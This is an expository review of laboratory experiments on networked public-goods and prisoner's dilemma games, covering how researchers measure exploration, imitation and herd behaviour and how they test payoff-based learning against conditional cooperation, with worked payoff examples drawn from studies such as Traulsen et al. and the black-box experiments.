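# Exploration and herd behaviour in experiments on networked public-goods games

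## What is a networked public-goods game, and what do experimenters record?

A public-goods game is a laboratory model of things that people pay for separately but enjoy together, such as clean air. Each player in a group has some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among the group, regardless of who contributed. In a networked public-goods game, the players are linked in a network, and a contribution benefits only the contributor's neighbours, the players directly linked to them. Economists, psychologists and biologists run these games with paid volunteers and record every choice. They use these records to try to work out how often people try something to see what it pays, whom they copy, and when they go along with the majority.

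### The standard game

*Public Goods*, Ledyard's (1993) survey of the early experiments, describes a simple version. Four students sit at a table with $5 each. Each privately puts any part of the $5 into an envelope, and the experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar contributed therefore returns 50 cents to every player, so the giver loses 50 cents and the other three gain $1.50 between them. If all four give everything, each goes home with $10 instead of $5. But whatever the other three do, a player ends up with more money by giving nothing.

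In general form, player i earns

e_i − c_i + (a/N) × (the sum of all N contributions)

where e_i is the player's endowment, c_i their contribution, a the multiplier and N the size of the group. The fraction a/N is the marginal per-capita return, or what a contributor gets back from each unit they contribute. The game is a dilemma when this return is below 1, so that giving costs the giver money, and a is above 1, so that giving enriches the group. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, used a common set of values: four players, 20 units each, a multiplier of 1.6 and hence a return of 0.4. With those numbers four full contributors earn 32 each, and four players who give nothing keep their 20. Someone who keeps everything while the other three give everything earns 44, and the three earn 24.

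Group size does not change this logic as long as the return stays the same. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes groups of 10 and of 100 with a return of 0.3. A player in either group loses 0.7 for each unit given, but if everyone in the larger group gave all 20 of their units, each would end up with 600.

### What usually happens

Ledyard puts typical contributions at 40% to 60% of the group optimum, which is more than purely selfish players would give. That average includes many people who give nothing or everything. In Suri and Watts's (2011) *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, players could give anything from 0 to 10 points, and roughly 70% of first-round contributions were either 0 or 10. Ledyard raises the possibility that typical contributions fall near the middle because confused subjects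 pick a number there. Most of Suri and Watts's players did not choose a middle number, although they had all played before and so were less likely to be confused.

Contributions then fall. In one early experiment that Ledyard tabulates, they went from 51% of the endowment in the first round to 19% in the last. Burton-Chellew and Guérin saw a drop from 49% to 18% over nine rounds in groups whose members learned only their own earnings after each round. They also cite an average decline of 2.4 percentage points per round across 237 games. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) point out in *The stability of conditional cooperation* that giving rarely disappears altogether.

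Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments*, called the decline in contributions a lingering puzzle. Andreozzi and colleagues divide the early explanations into two groups. The learning explanation is that players want money but misunderstand the game at first, and gradually discover that contributing loses them money. The other is that many players are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do and cut back once they see how little some others give. Both explanations predict a decline, so observing one is not enough to distinguish between them.

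Contributions do not always start at this level or fall over time. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions and 7,100 online participants, and found average contributions of 73% even where players could not punish each other. Some of their games let players chat, which Ledyard lists as one of the two strongest influences on giving, so the high average is less surprising. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) reports on groups of five in 134 Honduran villages. Some groups settled into lasting high contributions and others into lasting low ones, so an average across them would describe few groups well.

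The marginal per-capita return is Ledyard's other strong influence, but the newer evidence on it is mixed. *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions in the one-shot public goods game* found that contributions rose steeply as the return increased from about 0.37 to 0.55 and hardly at all above 0.7. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found no significant difference in contributions between returns of 0.4 and 0.8. Players in the first study made ten decisions, each with new partners, while those in the second made one. People may need a few rounds to take in the size of the return, but nobody has shown that this explains the different results.

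### Putting the game on a network

Suri and Watts motivate the network version with pollution: smog and acid rain do most of their damage nearby, so each person's conduct matters to a particular circle of others, and the circles overlap. Player i now earns

e_i − c_i + (a/(k+1)) × (the sum of contributions in i's neighbourhood)

The endowment e_i, contribution c_i and multiplier a have the same meanings as before. The degree k is the number of neighbours a player has. The multiplier is divided by k+1 because the neighbourhood consists of those k neighbours plus player i.

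Suri and Watts gave each of 24 players five neighbours and 10 points a round, for ten rounds. Suppose a is 2.4, which keeps the return at 0.4. If everyone in a neighbourhood gives 10, the player at its centre earns 24. If that player alone gives nothing, they earn 30. If nobody gives, everyone earns 10. The incentive to give nothing is the same as in an ordinary group of six. If the network consists of separate groups of six with everyone in each group linked, the formula reduces to the standard game. On any other network, a player's neighbours have neighbours whom the player is not linked to. The player can affect them only by changing what somebody in between does.

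None of this is visible from a player's seat. Suri and Watts built five networks, ranging from four separate groups to a random tangle of links, and on each of them every player saw five others on the screen. (Average contributions did not differ significantly between the five.)

### The two-choice version

Many network experiments replace the sliding scale of contributions with a yes-or-no decision. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues arranged people on a ring, with each linked to the nearest two, four or six others. A cooperator pays 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour receives b points, where b is 20, 40 or 60. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. Players make one choice for all their neighbours, so they cannot favour a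 generous neighbour over a stingy one. Rand and colleagues say this brings the game closer to a repeated public-goods game.

With k = 2 and b = 60, the earnings for one round are as follows.

| Neighbours who cooperate | Earnings from cooperating | Earnings from defecting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −20 | 0 |
| 1 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 120 − 20 = 100 | 120 |

Defecting always earns 20 points more, which is the cost of cooperating. If instead k = 4 and b = 20, a player with one cooperating neighbour earns 20 − 40 = −20 by cooperating and 20 by defecting. A cooperator profits only if at least three of the four neighbours cooperate. So someone who tries cooperation out of curiosity will probably get an encouraging result in the first game and a discouraging one in the second, though defecting earns more in both.

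Researchers usually summarise these payoffs by the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, which is the benefit one cooperator gives each neighbour divided by the cost paid per neighbour. (This c is a cost, not the contribution c_i.) The ratio is 6 in the table and 2 in the other example. The two cases fall on opposite sides of the condition b/c > k, under which evolutionary theorists expect cooperation to survive on a fixed network.

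In the contribution game, contributors get back part of what they contribute, whereas a cooperator in the two-choice game on Rand's ring gets nothing back. If the returned part is subtracted from the cost of contributing, both games have a private cost and an equal benefit to every neighbour. Some researchers don't distinguish between them. Ando, Nishi and Handcock (2025), in *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games*, describe as typical a networked public-goods game in which a cooperator pays 50 units per neighbour and each neighbour gains 100. Their players could also form and cut links between rounds, so a player who disliked a neighbour's choice could change their links instead of their own choice.

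### A session from start to finish

Rand and colleagues ran their game both in a laboratory and online. In the laboratory, 109 Yale students came in small groups to a room of 12 partitioned computers and played a practice round, then 50 real rounds. Each got $10 for completing the session plus $1 per 300 points, an average of $11.92 extra. For the online version, the experimenters recruited 1,163 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $3 plus an average of 93 cents for 15 rounds. They did not tell the online players how many rounds there would be, because people who know which round is last tend to defect as it approaches.

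Newer sessions are similar. Ando and colleagues recruited 120 people in November 2024 through Prolific, another online panel, and put them in groups of six. Each group played two practice rounds with AI counterparts, then seven rounds without knowing in advance how many there would be. *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games* describes 15-round games on Mechanical Turk, on networks that began with 30% of all possible links.

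Online experiments need all the players present at once. Suri and Watts built a panel of 152 people who had played before, announced game times the evening before, and held early arrivals in a virtual waiting room until all 24 seats had filled. Players then had 45 seconds for each of the first two rounds and 30 seconds for each later round. If someone missed a round, the software repeated their previous contribution. Rand and colleagues instead removed the seat of anyone who dropped out and connected the neighbours on either side. Repeating contributions hardly affects the averages, and Suri and Watts discarded games in which people had made too few of the choices themselves. It matters more in a study of switching, because an absent player whose last choice is repeated looks exactly like a person who never tries anything new.

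Suri and Watts tested whether people at home play like students in a laboratory by repeating an earlier experiment online, in groups of four. Contributions closely matched those in the original. Halving the pay from 1 cent to half a cent per point made little difference.

The usual control in network experiments is a reshuffled network, where players get new neighbours every round instead of keeping the same ones throughout. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed 400 players on a square grid, with 15 groups in fixed positions and 10 groups reshuffled. Reshuffling prevents assortment, the tendency of cooperators to meet other cooperators more often than defectors do. (If 70% of cooperators' neighbours cooperate and 40% of defectors' neighbours do, assortment is 0.3.) It also makes rewarding or punishing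 a neighbour pointless, because that neighbour will be somewhere else next round. Either effect could explain a difference between the two treatments.

Reshuffling may also interfere with learning. Ledyard describes an experiment by the economist James Andreoni, without a network, in which groups of five either stayed together or changed members each round. Over ten rounds, average contributions out of 50 tokens fell from 24.1 to 5.8 in the stable groups and from 25.4 to 12.2 in the changing groups. Under standard strategic theory, the stable groups should have given more. Ledyard suggests that people who face different partners each round get noisier evidence about the game and so learn more slowly. If so, the reshuffled control would be a poor baseline for studying how players learn.

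Experiments differ in what they show players after each round. Suri and Watts showed players their own contribution, each neighbour's contribution, and their own running total. Rand and colleagues showed each neighbour's choice, along with the round's earnings for the player and every neighbour. Players in the second design could therefore copy the neighbour who earned most. Players in most of Suri and Watts's networks could not work out who that was, because a neighbour's earnings depended on people they could not see.

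Burton-Chellew and Guérin varied this feedback between groups. Some groups saw nothing between rounds, some saw only their group-mates' choices, some saw only their own earnings, and some saw both. They separated the two because generous group-mates also raise a player's earnings, so a player who sees both figures drop and then gives less could be responding to either. Experimenters normally show earnings after every round, and *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* raises the awkward question of why they thought this necessary if they believed that players understood the game from the beginning.

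### From choices to motives

For each round, experimenters record each player's choice, the neighbours' choices and the player's earnings. They have to infer motives from the choices because the data don't include them.

In the earlier ring with k = 2 and b = 60, a player and one neighbour cooperated last round while the other neighbour defected. The player earned 40 and now defects. This could be exploration, which means trying a choice to learn what it earns. It could be imitation, which means copying a neighbour's choice because it earned more or because it is common. It could be reciprocity, which means answering others in kind, though here defecting also affects the neighbour who cooperated. It could be an error, such as a slip of the hand or a misreading of the instructions. If the player had earned 100 the round before, it could also be payoff-based learning, in which people adjust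 their choices according to whether their own earnings rose or fell and need not look at their neighbours.

Some terms in this field describe patterns that appear only over many choices. *Sustaining cooperation in laboratory public goods experiments* (Chaudhuri, 2010) defines conditional cooperation as contributions that rise and fall with a player's belief about the group's average contribution. In moody conditional cooperation, the response also depends on whether the player cooperated in the previous round. Herd behaviour is following the majority because it is the majority, even when one's own payoff gives no reason to. Joining a majority of defectors is a poor example, because defecting pays more anyway.

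Experimenters usually measure exploration by counting spontaneous switches, which are changes to a choice that no neighbour made in the last round. Evolutionary modellers call these mutations. The main advantage of this measure is that it excludes copying from the last round, but a spontaneous switch need not be exploration. A player with two cooperating neighbours who switches to defecting goes from 100 points to 120, and anyone who has understood the instructions knows this without trying it. A player who switches to cooperating among defectors immediately loses 20 points, so the motive cannot be a quick profit, but the switch may still be a slip or an invitation to the neighbours to cooperate. The measure also misses some exploration, since a curious player may try a choice that a neighbour made in the last round.

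Telling mistakes from deliberate choices is no easier. Ledyard observes that an apparent mistake may be a subtle form of sophisticated play. With only two choices, a player who tossed a coin every round would match any given neighbour's last choice about half the time, and *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* warns that one may mistake pure chance for imitation. Matching choices are therefore evidence of copying only if they occur more often than random play would produce.

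## How often do players make a choice that none of their neighbours is making?

In the experiment that first drew attention to this question, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010, *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*) found that players who had just made the same choice as all their neighbours spontaneously switched about a quarter of the time. Evolutionary models usually treat such switches as rare. Traulsen and colleagues argued that they were frequent enough to stop cooperators from forming lasting clusters, so a fixed network did not promote cooperation. However, part of their count is based on very few cases.

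### 400 students on a small grid

The players were 400 first-semester biology students, recruited in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn in 2003 and 2004 and divided into 25 groups of 16. Each group played on a 4×4 grid whose opposite edges joined, so everyone had exactly four neighbours. In 15 groups the players kept the same neighbours for all 25 rounds. In the other 10, the computer moved everyone to a random new position each round, so two players who were neighbours in one round had a 4 in 15 chance of being neighbours in the next. The students knew which kind of group they were in, but not how many rounds there would be.

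Players pressed YES to cooperate or NO to defect, and the choice applied to all four neighbours. When two cooperators met, each earned €0.30, and when two defectors met, each earned €0.10. When a cooperator met a defector, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each player's earnings for the round were the total from all four encounters.

| Neighbours who cooperate | Earnings from cooperating | Earnings from defecting |
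| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | €0.00 | €0.40 |
| 1 | €0.30 | €0.70 |
| 2 | €0.60 | €1.00 |
| 3 | €0.90 | €1.30 |
| 4 | €1.20 | €1.60 |

Defecting pays €0.40 more than cooperating in every row. Over 25 rounds, each player would earn €30 in a group that always cooperated and €10 in a group that always defected. A cooperator gives up €0.10 per neighbour and each neighbour receives €0.30, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is 3.

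Partitions hid the players from one another, and letters from a to p replaced their names. After each round, a small display showed each player their own and their four neighbours' choices and earnings. In the reshuffled groups, players got new neighbours after each round and could not see what those neighbours had done before.

In the first round, 70.0% of players with fixed neighbours and 70.6% of those with reshuffled neighbours cooperated. Cooperation then fell similarly in both treatments. The levels differed significantly only in round 4, and that difference was no longer significant once Traulsen and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. When Grujić and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found no significant difference in the rate of decline either, and median earnings were almost the same (€15.40 with fixed neighbours, €15.00 with reshuffled ones). They also found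 that 11 of the 400 players defected in every round and none cooperated in every round, so the other 389 made each choice at least once.

### Two ways of counting

Traulsen and colleagues began with a simple benchmark. Suppose that each player looks at last round's earnings, their own and their four neighbours', and adopts whichever choice earned the most. How many real decisions fit this rule? The fixed groups supply 5,760 decisions to check (240 players, each deciding 24 times after seeing a result). At first 62% fitted and 38% did not. The share that did not fit shrank by about 4% of itself each round, and the best-fitting formula for round t was

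0.38 × 0.962^(t−1)

In round 10 this gives 0.38 × 0.706, or about 27%. In round 25 it gives 0.38 × 0.395, or about 15%.

The 38% covers too much to be an exploration rate. A cooperator who sees a defecting neighbour earn more and keeps cooperating counts as a misfit, even though that player has not switched or tried anything new.

Grujić and colleagues also noticed that defection was almost always the best-paid choice in a neighbourhood, so nearly every defection looked like copying the best, and the share of decisions that fitted the rule was almost identical to the share of defections. The decisions that did not fit must then be roughly the cooperative ones. Earnings allow a rough check. Each cooperative choice costs the player €0.40 and brings the four neighbours €1.20 in total, so average earnings per round are €0.40 plus €0.80 times the cooperation rate. If the median of €15.40 is close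 to the average, about 27% of all choices were cooperative. The formula for the share of decisions that did not fit, with 70% used for the first round, also averages 27%. The fall in that share therefore largely reflects the decline of cooperation, and it is weak evidence that people explored less over time.

The narrower count, of spontaneous switches, rests on the 1,445 decisions in which a player had just made the same choice as all four neighbours:

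- Defectors among four defectors (1,400 cases) switched to cooperation with probability 0.25 ± 0.01.
- Cooperators among four cooperators (45 cases) switched to defection with probability 0.28 ± 0.07.

Grujić and colleagues tracked these switches round by round. The rate fell during the game but stayed substantial to the end, and the pattern did not differ significantly between fixed and reshuffled groups.

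### Does exploration lean towards defection?

Hou, She and colleagues (2025), in *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration*, report that Traulsen and colleagues found more switching from cooperation to defection than the reverse. They contrast this with the opposite pattern in Rand and colleagues' ring experiments, and build a model in which exploration can favour either cooperation or defection.

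Traulsen's numbers don't support the claim they are cited for. The two rates differ by 3 percentage points, and the uncertainty on the cooperators' rate alone is 7 points. That rate is based on 45 cases, so two more or two fewer people changing their minds would move it by over 4 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the error formula treats every decision as independent, but many came from the same people in the same groups.

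The two rates also come from different parts of the game. In the first round, 70% of players cooperated without having seen anyone else's choice, so the chance that a player and all four neighbours cooperated was 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17%. That makes about 40 cases among 240 players. Only 45 occurred in the whole experiment, so nearly all of them must come from the first round. By the same arithmetic, the first round would have produced fewer than one defector among four defectors, and the 1,400 cases of that kind come from later rounds. Because spontaneous switching became less common over time, the comparison is between cooperators when switching was most frequent and defectors averaged over the rest of the game. If defectors also switched more than 25% of the time early on, which seems likely, the small gap could vanish or reverse, so it is unclear whether cooperators or defectors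 explore more.

### How switching breaks up a cluster

In theory, a fixed network helps cooperators because they can end up next to one another and collect each other's benefits. Suppose that, with Traulsen's payoffs, two adjacent rows of the 4×4 grid cooperate, the other two defect, and everyone copies the best-paid choice they can see. Each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns €0.90, while each defector has one and earns €0.70. Every defector can see a cooperator who earned more, so all 16 players cooperate in the next round.

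Now let one player explore.

1. Everyone is cooperating and earning €1.20. One player switches to defection and earns €1.60, while the four neighbours drop to €0.90.
2. The best-paid player those four can see is the defector, so all four defect. Each of them earns €1.30, because three of their neighbours still cooperate. Six cooperators now have two defecting neighbours apiece and earn €0.60.
3. Those six copy the defectors beside them. Eleven players now defect, and five cooperators remain, one in the middle with the other four around it. The spread stops here. The middle player still earns €1.20, and the four others, who earn only €0.30, stay loyal because the best-paid defector they can see earns €1.00.
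4. If the middle player also tries defection, that player earns €1.60 and the four others earn nothing. They defect too, and cooperation is gone.

Two switches to defection inside a cluster of cooperators have been enough for defection to spread. Cooperation is much harder to restore, because a player who switches to it alone among defectors earns nothing, sees neighbours earning €0.70 and goes back to defecting.

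With rates like those in the experiment, clusters would rarely last a round intact. If each cooperator in a cluster of five has a 28% chance of switching, the chance that all five keep cooperating is 0.72⁵, or 19%. For all 16 players it is 0.5%. Real players copied the best-paid neighbour much less faithfully than in this example, so the steps show what the theory requires and how exploration disrupts it, not what happened in any of the groups.

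Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017), in *How mutation alters the evolutionary dynamics of cooperation on networks*, also found that random changes of strategy lowered cooperation, whatever the payoffs, the network or the number of cooperators. *How mutation alters fitness of cooperation in networked evolutionary games* (2017) attributes the harm to the destruction of local clusters, and reports that on grids it is greatest when cooperation is high. Similarly, the first switch in the example above removed 11 of the 16 cooperators. *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025) attributes the collapse of cooperation to defectors appearing too often inside clusters, and finds that cooperation can still dominate if mutations are infrequent and favour it strongly enough. This is one reason to find out whether exploring players tend towards cooperation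 or defection, which could not be determined from Traulsen's 45 cases.

Exploration does not always harm cooperation, however. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), two players meet repeatedly and can react to each other's earlier choices. An intermediate mutation rate raises cooperation in this setting because it destabilises populations of defectors. Players in Traulsen's fixed groups could also react to their neighbours' earlier choices, which models where everyone only copies leave out.

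### What the simulations showed

Traulsen and colleagues then simulated their experiment with players who either chose at random or copied their best-paid neighbour. A random choice between two options agrees with copying half the time, so the simulated players had to choose at random 76% of the time at the start to produce 38% visible misfits. By the formula, this rate of random choice falls to about 54% in round 10 and 30% in round 25.

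Fifteen simulated runs did not differ significantly from the fifteen real groups with fixed neighbours, and changing the simulated neighbours made almost no difference. Traulsen and colleagues concluded that random choice, not the network, drove the level of cooperation.

For comparison, they also ran the simulation without random choice. Surprisingly, pure copying did worse than the students. In *The Future of Social Experimenting*, a commentary on the experiment, Helbing and Yu (2010) pointed out that randomness had produced more cooperation and higher average earnings than copying alone would have. In their own simulation of pure copying, the pattern of choices froze after a few rounds, as the five cooperators did in the example above. Exploration had prevented clusters, but clusters would have made little difference on a grid this small and with these payoffs.

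Grujić and colleagues repeated the exercise on larger grids. Without random choice, cooperation with fixed neighbours dropped at first, then recovered as clusters formed and expanded, while with reshuffled neighbours it fell to zero. With random choice at the fitted rate, both versions gave the same low level of cooperation on every grid size they tried. This is the better evidence that exploration can cancel the benefit of a network, because fixed neighbours did sustain cooperation on these grids when there was no random choice.

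The simulations closely match the students' behaviour, but this is not independent evidence that the students were choosing at random. Grujić and colleagues explain that the best-paid neighbour is almost always a defector, so simulated players who copy will defect, and the only cooperators left are those who chose cooperation at random. The simulated level of cooperation therefore just follows the formula fitted to the misfits. In the real data the misfits were more or less the cooperators, so Traulsen and colleagues had in effect fitted a curve to cooperation and then recovered it. Someone who cooperated on principle in every round would also have raised the fitted rate of randomness. The simulations do show that clusters cannot form if people choose at random this often.

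The payoffs may also explain the lack of a network effect. Rand and colleagues observe that b/c was 3 and each player had four neighbours, so the condition b/c > k failed and theory did not predict that the network would help cooperators, even without exploration. (Hou and colleagues list the experiment among those that met the condition, but €0.30 divided by €0.10 is 3.) The condition comes from models in which players copy in proportion to earnings, and the two-row example shows that stricter copying can favour cooperators at a ratio of 3. Still, a single experiment with one set of payoffs can't show whether exploration undermined the network's effect or the network would not have helped anyway.

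Helbing and Yu worried instead that 25 rounds were too few. Random choice was fading, and they calculated that cooperation might recover after about 40 rounds, when the formula gives 8% misfits. They predicted this recovery only for a variant where each player also plays against themselves, and recommended at least 60 rounds to see it. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, 169 players on a larger grid kept their neighbours for 47 rounds and later, on a new grid, for 58. Cooperation settled near 20%. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, used the same 4×4 layout as Traulsen for 50 rounds, with payoffs chosen to satisfy the condition for cooperation. Cooperation dropped from 50% to around 30% in roughly the first ten rounds. It didn't recover in either experiment. Neither let players play against themselves, so the exact prediction remains untested,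 but playing more rounds doesn't seem to be enough to restore cooperation.

### What a spontaneous switch might be

Traulsen and colleagues acknowledge explanations other than exploration. A cooperator among four cooperators may defect to take the extra €0.40 before a neighbour does, or because they expect a neighbour to defect soon and don't want to be the victim.

Comparing fixed groups with reshuffled ones helps to test whether defectors switch to cooperation to invite their neighbours to do the same. An invitation is wasted on neighbours who are about to be replaced, so if many switches were invitations, fixed groups should have had more of them. Grujić and colleagues found no significant difference. This is evidence against invitations as the main cause, but the data are too noisy to rule out that they explain a modest share of the switches.

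Slips seem unlikely to explain much, since a quarter would be a very high error rate for people pressing one of two labelled buttons. Habitual mixing is harder to dismiss. A player who cooperates at random in one round out of four will show a switching rate of 0.25 when surrounded by defectors, even without any curiosity about the result. Models treat a player's last choice as their strategy, so every change of choice counts as a change of strategy. Grujić and colleagues add that players may look back further than one round, in which case a switch that appears to copy no one may be copying a neighbour's earlier choice.

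The noisy groups earned more than pure copiers would have, so Helbing and Yu suggest that people may switch deliberately because it pays. Each extra cooperative choice gains the group €0.80 but costs the person who makes it €0.40, so this explanation works only if people are generous or hope their neighbours will respond.

The measure excludes 4,315 of the 5,760 decisions because at least one neighbour had made a different choice from the player's. Of the remaining decisions, 97% were made by defectors whose neighbours were all defecting, so the measure mostly shows how often people try cooperating when no one around them does. To cover mixed neighbourhoods, Traulsen and colleagues assumed that players switch spontaneously there just as often, and added a chance of copying that rises with the other player's earnings. The assumption about spontaneous switching is untested, and the true rate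 could be higher or lower. Players who can see both choices and what they earn have less need to experiment, but may also feel freer to.

Hou and colleagues overstate the case when they call the spontaneous switch the only exploration that a laboratory can identify. Grujić and Lenaerts measured how widely cooperation levels varied, and found that the spread shrank over time when players could see their neighbours' earnings and held steady when they could not. They took this as a sign of less exploration, although the spread of a yes-or-no choice also shrinks whenever the average moves away from 50%. Experimenters can also ask players how they chose. The players in *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* filled in questionnaires after the game, and none claimed to have copied the best-paid neighbour. Traulsen and colleagues had measured all departures from that rule.

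## Do players explore to find out what the payoffs are?

Experimenters normally explain the payoffs before the first round, so in principle players have nothing to find out. Researchers disagree about how well players understand the explanation. If many start out unsure what contributing costs them, some of their switching is exploration in the strict sense of trying choices to learn the payoffs. Players who understand the game from the start must be switching for some other reason, and this would be nearly everyone if the explanation works. The dispute has mostly been about why contributions decline in ordinary public-goods games, so most of the evidence comes from groups, not networks.

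### Two accounts of the decline

In the conditional-cooperation account, players know from the first round that giving costs them money, but they give anyway because they care about fairness. They usually overestimate how generous the others will be, and they give less as they lower their estimate. How quickly giving collapses should then depend on who is in the group. Supporters of this view hold that one can "safely assume that the players understood the game", a claim that Burton-Chellew and West (2021) quote and dispute in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*.

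Burton-Chellew and West defend the learning account, which they call the confused-learners hypothesis. Other people's choices matter to a confused learner only because they affect earnings.

Early studies estimated that about half of players are confused, while later ones estimated 4% to 10%. The later studies used the strategy method, in which each player states in advance how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. Players therefore don't have to guess what others will give, so supporters of conditional cooperation interpret a schedule that rises with others' contributions as a preference. But a player who wrongly believes that matching others is the way to make money would fill in the same schedule.

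### Inside the black box

*Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues, 2016) studied how people learn when none of them understands the game. Players received 40 coins a round and could put any number of them into a virtual "black box". They were told that the box calculated their payout from the coins they put in, using a mathematical function with a random component. They were actually playing a public-goods game in groups of four, and the supposedly random component was the other three players' contributions. After each round, players saw only their own contribution and payoff. They had nobody to copy or resent and no payoff formula to reason from, so any systematic improvement had to come from their own record of contributions and earnings.

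The 236 participants, none of whom had played a public-goods game before, came to a laboratory in Oxford in sessions of 12 or 16. Each played four games of 20 rounds, with new random groups every round. In two games the multiplier was 1.6, so players got back 0.4 for each coin they gave and did best by giving nothing. In the other two it was 6.4, so they got back 1.6 per coin and did best by giving all 40. Including both multipliers helps distinguish learning from a general drift towards keeping one's money, which would lower contributions in all four games. A learner should give more over time when the multiplier is 6.4 and less when it is 1.6.

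Two of each player's games were black boxes. In the other two, players knew the rules and saw what their group had contributed and, in some sessions, what the others had earned. The main analysis covers the 124 players who played the black-box games first, which gives 4,960 decisions.

When the return was low, contributions moved from near-random amounts towards little or nothing, at almost the same rate as in ordinary public-goods games. When the return was high, contributions tended to split, with some players finding that full contribution was best and others never finding this out.

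### How players search

Nax and colleagues then looked at how players changed their contributions from one round to the next, depending on whether their earnings had just fallen. They tested several search rules from the theory of trial-and-error learning. Four of them are these:

- Asymmetric inertia: a player is more likely to repeat a contribution after earnings have held steady or risen than after they have fallen.
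- Search volatility: when a player does change, the change is less predictable after a fall.
- Search breadth: when a player does change, the new contribution is on average further from the old one after a fall.
- Directional bias: a player who has just raised their contribution will next contribute more if earnings held up than if they fell. A player who has just lowered it will next contribute less if earnings held up than if they fell.

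A search can be broad without being volatile, as it would be if everyone cut their contribution by exactly 15 coins after a bad round. The published paper adds a fifth rule, reversion, under which players who try something new and then earn less tend to go back to what they did before.

The results from the black boxes, in coins unless marked otherwise, are as follows.

| | After steady or rising earnings | After falling earnings |
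| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept the same contribution | 33% | 23% |
| Spread of changes (standard deviation) | 13.6 | 15.6 |
| Average size of a change | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Average next change, having just given more | −1.6 | −6.5 |
| Average next change, having just given less | +2.5 | +5.5 |
| Went back to the earlier contribution | 8% | 21% |

For example, suppose a player in the low-return game puts in 10 coins and the other three put in 50 between them. The player earns 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 54. In the next round the player puts in 20 and the others put in 75, so the player earns 20 + 0.4 × 95 = 58, which is 4 more. The player is now relatively likely to put in 20 again, and any change will probably be modest. If the player then puts in 25 and the others put in only 50, the player earns 15 + 0.4 × 75 = 45, which is 13 less. A change is now more likely and will probably be larger and harder to predict,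 and the next contribution will tend to be lower than it would have been after a good round. The player may well go back to 20.

The first lesson this player learned was wrong. Contributing ten extra coins in the second round lost the player 6, but the others contributed 25 more coins, which added 10 and hid the loss. In the third round the player's payoff fell by 13. Only 3 of that came from the player's own five extra coins, and the other 10 came from other people.

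All the differences in the table are statistically significant, but some are small. Players changed their contribution in 77% of cases after their payoff fell and in 67% after a good round, so most of the searching happened regardless of how the last round had gone. Directional bias is also weaker than its name suggests. Players who had raised their contribution then cut it by an average of 1.6 coins if they had done well and 6.5 if they had done badly, so a good result only made the cut smaller. Contributions that have just gone up tend to be high, which leaves more room to move down than up.

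Players also searched unevenly, mostly trying a handful of round numbers. In the working-paper version of the study, Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2013) counted 3,081 multiples of five among the 4,960 contributions, or 62%. Only nine of the 41 possible amounts are multiples of five, so random choice would have produced about 22%.

The most informative test concerns players who kept the same contribution for two rounds but saw their earnings change because other people had contributed differently. A fall in earnings made these players 13 percentage points more likely to change their contribution in the next round than a rise did. These players could learn very little from the fall about whether their own contribution was a good one, so disappointment seems to have prompted their search more than evidence did.

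The same search patterns appeared when players knew the rules, and Nax and colleagues concluded that some people act as if they were in a black box even when they are not. But in this condition, the directional bias after a player had lowered their contribution shrank to half a coin, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A more serious problem is that when players know the rules and can see others' contributions, their earnings fall mostly when groupmates give less, and a conditional cooperator would also react to that.

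### Why some games are harder to learn

In the example above, other people's contributions drowned out the effect of the player's own. Burton-Chellew and West turned this into a measure that they call influence, which is the share of the possible range of a player's earnings that the player controls:

influence = |1 − r| / (|1 − r| + r(N − 1))

Here r is the marginal per-capita return and N is the group size, with the endowment set to 1. The numerator is the most a player can lose by contributing when r is below 1. The denominator adds r(N − 1), the most a player can gain from the others' contributions. In a group of three with a return of 0.4, influence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.8), or 43%. Raising the return to 0.8 cuts it to 11%, and enlarging the group to 12 with the return still at 0.4 cuts it to 12%.

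A confused learner should therefore learn fastest in the first of these three games. Burton-Chellew and West put 216 people through black boxes with these settings for 16 rounds, with 20 coins a round, and analysed each person's first box. In the game with 43% influence, contributions fell from 46% to 15%. In the other two games, contributions finished at just over 50%, which suggests no learning on average. When asked afterwards what the experiment was about, 57% wrote something about risk, gambling or investment, and at most five people mentioned anything social.

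They then tested the same idea on published data from 237 standard public-goods games in 129 studies, with 17,940 participants, groups of 2 to 100 and returns from 0.02 to 0.8. Contributions started at 49% on average and fell faster in small groups and where the return was low, as expected if players are confused learners. Influence predicted the speed of decline better than group size and return did as separate variables.

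Two further results point the same way. Influence mattered less in games that showed players their groupmates' earnings, and contributions generally fell faster in those games. In any one round, all members of a group receive the same amount from the common fund, so whoever gave less has earned more. Players who see their groupmates' earnings can learn this without trying anything themselves, but the display would have taught them nothing if they had already understood the payoffs.

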